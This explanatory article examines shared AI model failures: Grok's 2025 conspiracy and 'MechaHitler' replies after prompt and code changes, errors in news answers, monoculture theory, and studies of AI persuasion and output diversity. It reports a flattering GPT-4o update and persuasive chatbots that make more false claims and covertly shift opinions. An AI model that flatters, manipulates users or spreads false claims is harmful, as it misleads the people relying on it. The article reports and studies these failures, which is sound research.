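Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt for these replies. According to an xAI statement reproduced by IT-Online, the new prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated posts.

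Users noticed quickly because the replies were public, and Grok appeared normal again by the next day, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that the company didn't name the person responsible. xAI then published Grok's system prompts, tightened its review of changes and announced a 24-hour monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

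The July incident had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated some of the code that runs before the model produces a reply. The update brought back old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update*. Musk, by contrast, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

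xAI stressed that the July fault was independent of the underlying language model, as KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reports. In the earlier notation, both incidents changed the context and left p alone. That made them quick to reverse, since xAI didn't need to retrain anything. It also made them easy to cause. In May, one edit to one piece of text was enough to change replies across the service.

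xAI published its prompts after the May incident, but this did not prevent the one in July. Readers can check the text xAI intends to use, but they may not see what other code adds to it.

These explanations come from xAI itself, and the number of people affected is uncertain. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, reported that Grok had replied to "dozens of posts" in May, but far more people may have read the replies because anyone on X could see them.

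### Errors that no update introduced: news answers in 2025

Many shared errors don't start with a faulty release. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. They asked each assistant the same 30 news questions in 14 languages, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

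The journalists found a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. Poor sourcing was the most common, in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. Most of that gap came from sourcing.

Gizmodo's *AI Assistants Get News Wrong 45% of the Time, Study Finds* describes two errors that came from outdated information. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. A model's training cut-off date can cause the first kind of error, and retrieving an old article can cause the second.

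The 45% figure should be read with some caution. Each question asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. Few ordinary users ask for this, and it may have made sourcing problems more common. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, because they want AI companies to give them more control over their content. The request for particular sources is less likely to have affected the accuracy figure, and one answer in five is still a high rate.

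Answers to the same question also tended to be good or bad together. Leaving sourcing aside, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 9%, on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, to 48%, on whether Trump was starting a trade war. With about 90 answers to each question, chance alone can't plausibly explain that range. But the correlation was far from complete. If every question's rate lies between 9% and 48%, the formula for ρ gives at most about 0.2. That limit applies to two answers picked from any of the assistants and languages. Two answers from the same assistant in the same language could be much more closely correlated.

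A Reuters Institute survey cited by EBU (2025) found that about 7% of people who follow news online, and 15% of those under 25, used AI assistants to get it. No update or sudden change alerted these users to errors. Journalists had to check answers by hand to find them, and the results were published four months after the tests. No single reversal removed the errors, although in the BBC's own tests the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in the first round, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. The assistants have changed a great deal since then, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

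### Corrections spread the same way

A developer can correct a shared model for everyone at once, since a new system prompt can apply to every user's next answer. By contrast, when a medical society changes its advice on a drug, the news has to reach doctors one by one, and some will keep giving the old advice for years.

OpenAI's release notes describe two smaller faults. In June 2025, the company withdrew an update to its o4-mini model because automated monitoring had detected an increase in answers flagged for their content. In January 2026, while reducing GPT-5.2's reasoning time on some settings, it accidentally reduced it on the "Extended" setting too.

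| Fault | What changed | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions added by code | Public replies on X | 16 hours |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Public replies on X | About a day |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | User feedback and internal monitoring | About five days |
| o4-mini, June 2025 | Model version | Automated monitoring | Less than a week |
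| GPT-5.2, January 2026 | Reasoning time | Not stated | 25 days |

The least visible fault in these five incidents lasted longest, though five incidents at two companies can't establish a general rule. Anyone could see that Grok was praising Hitler, but a subscriber whose chatbot reasons for less time than it should may get slightly worse answers with no reason to suspect a fault. A factual error can last even longer, because people who ask a question usually don't know the answer.

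A correction also applies only to later answers. Restoring the old GPT-4o did not help anyone who had already quit a job on the updated version's advice. The flattering conversations could stay in users' chat histories, which ChatGPT's memory had begun to draw on that month.

### The theory of monoculture

A monoculture exists when many people or institutions rely on the same model. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field grows the same variety. Most of the theory is about algorithms that rank job applicants.

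In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a model of two firms that take turns hiring from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate shared one. Hedden and Raghavan explain that in some cases each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two firms together hire worse people than if both had used their own. With the shared algorithm, the second firm to choose repeats the mistakes in the first firm's ranking, whereas its own algorithm would have added new information.

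Something similar can happen with advice. Suppose 101 voters each have an independent adviser who is right 60% of the time, and a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer is right 70% of the time. Each voter who wants to be right has a reason to switch to the chatbot. But if they all switch, the majority is right 70% of the time instead of 98%. If the advisers' errors had a correlation of 0.1, their majority would have been right only about 73% of the time, so switching would lower the majority's accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. A chatbot that was right 75% of the time would then be an improvement for the group as well as for each voter.

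In 2022, Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, as well as Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, warned that if every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant whom it misjudges may be rejected everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues call this effect "outcome homogenization" and worry that it could entrench social hierarchies.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how many algorithms employers use, so the same number of people end up without a job. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. Any given candidate misses out in two of the six possible orders if the firms share a ranking, and in 12 of the 36 possible combinations if they rank separately, so the chance is a third either way. For groups, they argue, the result depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one is certain to shut a group out, while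 using a mixture might not. If none of them does, sharing one can't shut out a whole group, but using a mixture still can.

This reply works for jobs because only one firm can hire a given candidate. Chatbot answers have no such limit, so a million people can get the same wrong advice about ibuprofen. Hedden and Raghavan accept a similar point about film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor, and they leave medicine to future work. Their defence against the charge of exclusion therefore offers little reassurance about shared factual errors.

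They take the loss of information more seriously but give three reasons why it may be smaller than the simple models suggest:

- Separate advisers make correlated errors too, so replacing them with one shared source loses less than the models assume.
- Firms that would gain from knowing something their rivals don't will look for other sources. In one theoretical result that Hedden and Raghavan cite, the outcome when firms choose freely is always at least half as good as the best possible one.
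- A shared algorithm can pool many separate ones. In simulations with 1,000 job candidates, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, followed closely by separate rankings and then by an ordinary shared ranking.

The second reason applies better to an investor or a journalist than to a patient, who gains nothing from having unusual information about a drug. The third doesn't clearly favour language models, even though they learn from text by millions of people. Training on many writers is different from averaging independent estimates, because thousands of pages can contain the same mistake when their writers copied it from one another.

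Hedden and Raghavan think the loss of experimentation is perhaps the most compelling objection. Suppose there are two exercises for back pain, and each new patient chooses the one with the better record so far. If the better exercise has a few unlucky early results, everyone who relies on the same record will abandon it, and nobody will produce the evidence that would show it is better. Several groups with separate records are less likely to all make that mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a single shared record is more likely than separate records to leave society wrong about which option is better.

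A little randomness can prevent this, as can a few people who ignore the advice. A chatbot's random sampling may therefore help. At any temperature above 0, a model that is evenly split between the exercises will recommend each to about half of its users. Someone would still have to collect the patients' results, because the model doesn't learn from them during ordinary use.

When many users rely on one model, anyone who wants to manipulate its advice also has a single target. A company that works out how to get its product into one chatbot's answers can reach all of that chatbot's users, which is one reason for rules on what a model may promote. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that pooling many measures into an average makes manipulation harder, because a trick that raises the score on one measure raises the average less.

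### Whether different companies' models make the same mistakes

If Karim doubts ChatGPT's answer, he can ask Claude or Gemini. How much he gains depends on how often the models are wrong together. Two studies from 2025, one by Elliot Kim and colleagues and the other by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that separately trained models agreed more than their accuracy alone would predict. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that the amount of excess agreement depends heavily on what researchers expect from independent models. (Raghavan is also an author of Hedden and Raghavan's paper and of the 2021 hiring model, so these aren't three independent opinions.)

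The simplest baseline uses only the two models' accuracies, p₁ and p₂. Independent models should both be right or both be wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the hard half right, independently of the other. Both still average 80%, but they now match on 76% of questions. The extra eight points come entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions.

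Jo and colleagues allowed for this with item response theory, a method that psychologists use to analyse exams. It gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They applied it to two collections of multiple-choice results, one covering 72 models on 14,042 questions and the other 451 models on 11,994 questions. Once they included question difficulty, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

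This doesn't prove that the models' errors are independent, because the method estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the method classifies the questions it affects as hard, and the shared errors don't show up as excess correlation. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by first analyzing OpenAI's models alone. Those models probably share designs and training data, but their excess correlations looked like noise. When they added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared.

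Jo and colleagues conclude that the data for the smaller collection, which included the GPT and Claude families, can't settle whether there is a monoculture. In the larger collection, mostly models with openly available weights, the models formed groups that matched their developers and families better than their skills, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some real monoculture. Other researchers have also found strong similarities in free-text answers, but these are harder to test because there is no agreed baseline for how much independent models should resemble each other.

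The reason two models fail together hardly matters to Karim. In the example with easy and hard questions, when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 40% of the time, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. His second opinion is therefore weaker than it looks, even though neither model copied the other. The reason matters much more to a regulator deciding whether more competition would help. More companies could reduce mistakes that come from shared training data, but they wouldn't make hard questions easier.

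## How far a chatbot's answers move one person's opinions

The effect of a slanted answer on public opinion depends on how much it changes each person's views, as well as how many people it reaches. Researchers measure that change by randomly assigning some people to read a chatbot's text or talk with it, giving the others something else, and comparing the two groups' opinions afterwards.

In many of these experiments, people rate how strongly they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A shift of 10 points means the average rating rose from, say, 45 to 55, not that 10% of people changed sides. In other experiments, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation of people's opinions, which makes it easier to compare studies that used different scales.

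### Accurate answers with a slant

People sometimes adopt an AI's answer without hearing any argument for it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's judgment. They changed their answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Few people have a stake in how a group of faces looks, so political opinions should be harder to move.

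Someone who asks a chatbot about an old strike probably just wants to know what happened. The answer can be accurate and still favour one side through its choice of facts and words. This is called a latent slant if nobody asked for it and it comes from the model's training.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent slant affects readers. Their 1,912 participants, chosen to resemble the US population, each read about two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led to the creation of Ethnic Studies departments. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told only to act as a historian and teacher. Two further groups read summaries that GPT-4o had been told to frame in a liberal or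 a conservative way. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

| Summary | Average opinion afterwards (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
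| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved readers half as far as the deliberately liberal ones. But if each version had about 480 readers, the margin of error is roughly 0.13 standard deviations, so the true effect of the default summaries could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the default summaries made no significant difference in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate support for there being no effect at all. But the overall effect is an average of the effects in the groups, so it can't be real if the effect in every group is zero. Either the effect is small in every group and each had too few people to detect it, or the overall result is partly due to chance.

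The comparison also can't show whether GPT-4o or Wikipedia was closer to neutral. The lean doesn't seem limited to these two events, because GPT-4o also framed a wide range of similar ones liberally by default, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. Other models, including those now in ChatGPT, may lean less or in another direction. Tests of political even-handedness can reveal such a lean in a model's answers, but researchers need an experiment on people to find out whether it changes readers' opinions.

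A companion study, *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), found that people who read AI summaries of historical events scored higher on a knowledge test than people who read Wikipedia articles or blog posts by experts. So a reader may learn more about the Seattle strike from an AI summary and, if the first result holds up, become slightly more sympathetic to strikes.

### Writing with a biased assistant

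In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published an experiment in *Science Advances* on autocomplete, which offers suggestions while people are putting their own views into words. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays on social issues, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. Some wrote alone, and others got suggestions from an AI model that the researchers had secretly set up to favour one side. The model leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified crops, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts, according to *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Participants' views moved towards the model's position whichever way it leaned, but UNN gives no figure for the size of the shift.

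The suggestions also moved people more than similar suggestions presented as static text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the researchers attribute this to users writing the biased view themselves, which psychologists have found can change a person's attitude. Attention might also explain some of the difference, because people have to read a suggestion to decide whether to accept it, but they can easily skim a block of text.

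Most participants didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own thinking had changed, according to Scientific American. An earlier version of the experiment produced the same pattern, and the assistants swayed people again when the team repeated it with a second topic, AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports. At that time, autocomplete offered only short completions. Gmail now suggests whole emails, Naaman points out in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

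Help with writing doesn't change people's opinions by itself. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), an AI assistant suggested messages to people arguing about politics online. Their partners thought the conversations went better, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views, but their policy positions didn't change. That assistant was designed to improve the conversation, while Naaman's team designed theirs to favor one side. The slant of the suggestions therefore seems to matter more than whether a machine made them. Ordinary autocomplete has only the slant it picked up in training, so it probably changes opinions less than the assistants in the 2026 experiment did.

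Telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. But in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, found that emphasising an AI's risk of error, rather than its accuracy, made people less likely to follow its wrong recommendations and to pick up its biases. Warnings may have helped there because a medical recommendation can be wrong, so a warned user knows what to look for, whereas half a sentence about the death penalty may contain nothing to check.

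### Chatbots told to persuade

Chatbots told to persuade people have the largest effects. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), people talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. More than 2,000 people took part in the US experiment and talked for about six minutes. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. This was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

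Brewminate reports that Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Donald Trump after talking with a chatbot that favoured him, and that the average shift in Canada and Poland was about ten points. The US effect may have been smaller because Americans had already heard so much about both candidates.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, talked with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

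In an earlier experiment, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither an interactive exchange nor a message tailored to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This may conflict with the UK study only because the earlier experiment was smaller. The UK study's gaps between conversation and text were about three points, which a smaller experiment can easily miss.

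The two studies' results are closer on tailoring. When the models in the UK study had information about a participant, such as age, party and reasons for holding an opinion, they moved opinions only 0.43 points further on average. In the five-day trial at Google DeepMind, participants liked a chatbot with memory no better than one without. These results give little support to the fear that a chatbot will find each user's weaknesses, though ChatGPT's memory of a long-term user holds much more information than a questionnaire does.

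### More claims, and more of them false

Of the eight instructions tested in the UK study, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than either. Across the instructions, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

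Overall, a second AI system rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% with the instruction to use facts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive conditions would move people 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

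The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product, since a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes probably runs out of ones it has learned well and moves on to ones it has learned badly. Errors can also favour one side. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the election experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that gaps in what models "know" can spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when the models are told to be truthful.

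An ordinary update can change how persuasive and how accurate a model is. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, were about the same size and differed only in their later training. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, while the researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in the computing used to train a model would add only 3.2 points. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower. OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make the model more persuasive about British politics.

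Small developers can get similar gains. The researchers had an open model with 8 billion weights generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's.

### AI against trained human persuaders

A ten-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how far a skilled person could move opinions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with five groups of human persuaders. Participants exchanged typed messages about one of ten UK policies for a median of 14 minutes, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

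| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Further shift produced by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the policies themselves, and most of the human groups could win bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance.

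The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it match the debaters' length and speed. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under the restriction, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Because the restriction changed length and speed together, the researchers can't tell which mattered more, but chatbots' everyday answers are both long and instant.

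The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

The researchers also tested whether AI could change what people do. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. An unexpected pound is easy to give away, so the gap might differ for larger or regular donations.

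### How quickly the effect fades

In the 2025 UK study, about 40% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later. In the election experiments, roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

The 2026 study had a much longer follow-up, in which 2,782 of its participants rated the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In a separate follow-up after about four and a half months, the effect on donations had disappeared.

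If people kept 40% of the remaining shift in opinion each month, only 1% would be left after five months and practically nothing after ten. The 2026 follow-up found that about 14% remained. Most of the shift therefore seems to fade quickly, while a small part lasts. The size of that part is uncertain because the 1.9-point estimate has a margin of 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the 2025 and 2026 studies used different models.

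### Correcting mistaken beliefs

A chatbot that can change people's opinions can also improve them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, asked Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. In the first group they surveyed, 93% believed at least one of the claims. They then had 2,144 people who believed at least one talk briefly with GPT-4.1, which they had instructed to argue for the economists' view, stay truthful and invent no evidence.

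Among people who got no warning about bias, agreement with the mistaken claim fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Of those who had agreed strongly, 34% ended up not agreeing at all or preferring the economists' position. Both Democrats and Republicans changed their minds.

The true effect is probably somewhat smaller. Everyone in the experiment had the conversation, so there was no comparison group to show how far ratings would have fallen without it. Some drop was likely even without the conversation, because the researchers picked people who had just given a high rating, and such people often give a lower one the next time.

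The researchers also varied what people read beforehand. Some saw a message saying that ChatGPT's training data was biased against their party, along with details of political donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from the other side. This warning cut the change in belief by 28%. If 0.2 of the 1.2 points would have happened anyway, it removed about a third of the real effect. People who saw it wrote more and argued back more. Warnings of bias against a person's own party also weakened persuasion significantly more than a general warning that AI can be biased, which may help explain why Naaman's warnings failed.

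Earlier research cited by DiGiuseppe and Robison found that conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, but can also persuade people to believe them. If a person can't tell true claims from false ones, which of these happens depends on the developer and whoever wrote the AI's instructions.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

Participants in all the large persuasion experiments were paid to discuss a topic that someone else had chosen. In the election experiments, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Few people would choose to spend 15 minutes debating a policy such as rent control with a chatbot. However, participants in the 2025 UK study could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they carried on for seven. People who choose a chatbot themselves may also trust it more than volunteers who are testing one.

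Everyday users also hear from friends, newspapers and rival politicians, and these sources can undo a shift that an experiment measures a minute after the conversation. The alternative to a chatbot also matters, because most people who don't ask one will get their information somewhere else. Luettgau and colleagues (2026), whose work Hackenburg and colleagues cite, found that conversations with AI increased people's political knowledge about as much as their own internet searches did. Shu's experiment accounts for this better than most because it compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, which many readers would otherwise have used.

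Opinions about strikes or British policy are also easier to measure than votes. These figures may not hold for the models people use now, since a single update to GPT-4o changed its persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

### From a small average to a changed majority

Even a shift too small for anyone to notice can matter in a divided population. Suppose that opinions on a policy follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with half the population on each side of the midpoint. If everyone moves by δ standard deviations in the same direction, the share of people who cross the midpoint is

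Φ(δ) − 0.5

where Φ(δ) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point δ standard deviations above its centre. For small shifts this is about 0.4 × δ. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations therefore moves about 2% of people across the midpoint and turns a 50–50 split into 52–48. So many people cross because the curve is highest in the middle, where a small push is enough.

The table applies the formula to some of the measured effects. For effects measured in points, it assumes that opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points.

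| Shift | In standard deviations | Share who cross the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.05 | 2.0% |
| AI persuasion, five to ten months later | 0.08 | 3.0% |
| Default GPT-4o summary instead of Wikipedia | 0.14 | 5.6% |
| Summary with a deliberate liberal framing | 0.28 | 11.0% |
| AI persuasion, straight afterwards | 0.52 | 19.7% |

These figures would hold only if everyone were exposed and moved the same way, and neither is true. In the Reuters Institute's six-country survey, 24% of people used AI to look for information in a given week. If only those people were exposed, and their opinions were otherwise typical, the 2% would shrink to about 0.5%. Only some of them would ask about the policy, which would reduce it further.

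Whether everyone moves by the same amount matters less. If one person in 20 moves by a full standard deviation and the rest don't move, the average shift is still 0.05 standard deviations, and about 1.7% of the population crosses the midpoint. The direction of the shift and where people start both matter a great deal. Two chatbots with opposite slants and equal audiences would cancel each other out. In Shu's experiment, the conservative summaries mainly affected readers who were already conservative, and making them more conservative moves nobody across the midpoint.

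A bell curve is a reasonable guess for opinions on a policy that few people have thought about, but not for opinions on two well-known candidates. Voters might instead form two equal camps on opposite sides of the midpoint, each a bell curve centred 2.5 of its own standard deviations away. Hardly anyone would be undecided, and the same shift of 0.05 overall standard deviations would move only about 0.2% of voters across the midpoint. In a population split 60–40 on a single bell curve, the shift would move nearly 2% across, but the same side would keep its majority.

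If a chatbot moves everyone's opinions by the same amount in the same direction, those opinions stay as far apart as they were before. Whether a model shifts its users' opinions is therefore a separate question from whether it makes those opinions more alike.

The calculation also assumes that the shift lasts until people vote or decide. Most of the effect of one conversation would have faded by then, but a latent slant could recur in later answers. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about Shu's study, warns that these modest effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. They could also level off after the first few answers, and neither that study nor the persuasion experiments tested which happens.

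## Whether users of the same model come to say and think the same things

A chatbot makes its users more alike only if it moves people with different views towards the same view, or gives them the same words and ideas. Many researchers have measured how varied a model's answers are, but fewer have measured how varied people are after using a model, which is harder and more important.

How much a model's answers vary is a poor guide to how much its users differ. Suppose Anna and Karim each ask for a short story about a physicist, and both get one about Albert Einstein. If Karim replaces Einstein with his old physics teacher, the finished stories differ although the answers matched. The model can also make the two users less alike, for example by giving one of them a story about Lise Meitner when neither could have named any physicist but Einstein.

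### Counting the claims in a set of answers

Epistemic diversity is the range of different claims about the world in a set of answers. A plain count of distinct claims measures it badly, because a claim that appears in nearly every answer counts the same as one that turns up once. Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat, takes account of how common each claim is:

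D = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is one claim's share of all the claims in the sample, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over every distinct claim. If four claims are equally common, each has a share of 0.25 and D is 4. If one claim has a share of 0.85 and three others have 0.05 each, D is about 1.8. The answers still contain four claims, but they are only about as varied as answers split evenly between two claims.

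D pools the claims from all the answers, so it can't show which users saw which claims. A model that lists the same four claims in every answer scores 4, and so does a model that gives each user just one of the four, picked at random. Users of the first model all learn the same things, while users of the second each learn less but differ in what they know. A rising score could therefore mean that answers have become fuller without varying more between users.

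### Twenty-seven models and a web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, applied this measure to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, from Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT families. Their 155 topics ranged from nuclear weapons to K-pop and included well-known people and events from 12 countries. They put each topic into the same 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay. Another language model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other.

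The researchers trimmed the samples until each covered about the same share of the claims its model would eventually produce. Taking the same number of claims from every model would have been unfair, because a more varied model takes longer to run out of new ones. They estimated each sample's share mainly from the number of claims that appeared only once. For example, if 200 of 1,000 sampled claims appear once, the next claim has roughly a one-in-five chance of being new, so the sample covers about 80%.

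Diversity generally rose over the three years, except in the Qwen family, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains of any single generation. The rise is good news that studies of one moment can't show, but a web search was still more diverse than every model. The researchers typed each topic into Google and took up to 40 of the top pages. The pages scored 3,110 on average, 18.7% more than the 2,621 scored by GPT-5, the best model. The true gap is probably larger, because the pages covered a smaller share of what the web contains. A press release, University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reported that GPT-5 gave at least 18.7% less varied information, but GPT-5's score was 15.7% lower than search's.

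The comparison is about what a whole population could come across, since hardly anyone reads 40 web pages about the Berlin Wall or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways. One person who reads a single long chatbot answer may well see more claims than someone who opens only the first search result.

Wright and colleagues estimated that models working from their weights alone scored about 940 on average, and that retrieval raised this by about 656. Larger models did worse than smaller ones, with estimated scores of about 1,130 for a small model, 910 for a medium-sized one and 724 for a large one.

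The researchers suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same material. Another possible reason is that small models make more errors. The measure doesn't check whether a claim is true, so an invented date counts as a distinct claim. Web pages contain mistakes too, which may account for some of their lead over GPT-5. Errors wouldn't explain the rise over time, since newer models generally make fewer factual errors.

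The gains from retrieval also varied by country. They were larger for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China, and they correlated with the variety of the search results (0.73 across countries). The researchers had searched from the US. They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and the local ones significantly more for none. The prompts were in English, so someone who asks in Korean about a Korean politician might get an answer that better reflects Korean sources.

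### Essays by models and by people

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human writers, a more suitable baseline than a list of web pages if the worry is about public debate. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates that *The New York Times* ran on its website, and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. They gave the same questions to five models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax.

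A language model extracted the main argument of each essay and judged which arguments in the same debate largely overlapped. An argument counted as unique if only one writer in the group made it. Because matches are more likely in larger groups, the researchers calculated how often each argument would be unique in a sample of at most five writers. In a debate with nine writers, an argument that two of them share has a 50% chance of looking unique in a sample of five.

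| | Human writers | Models given only the question | Models asked for varied essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% | 45% to 82%, depending on the model |
| Unique main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% | – |
| Unique supporting arguments among essays with the same main argument, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% | 22.9% |
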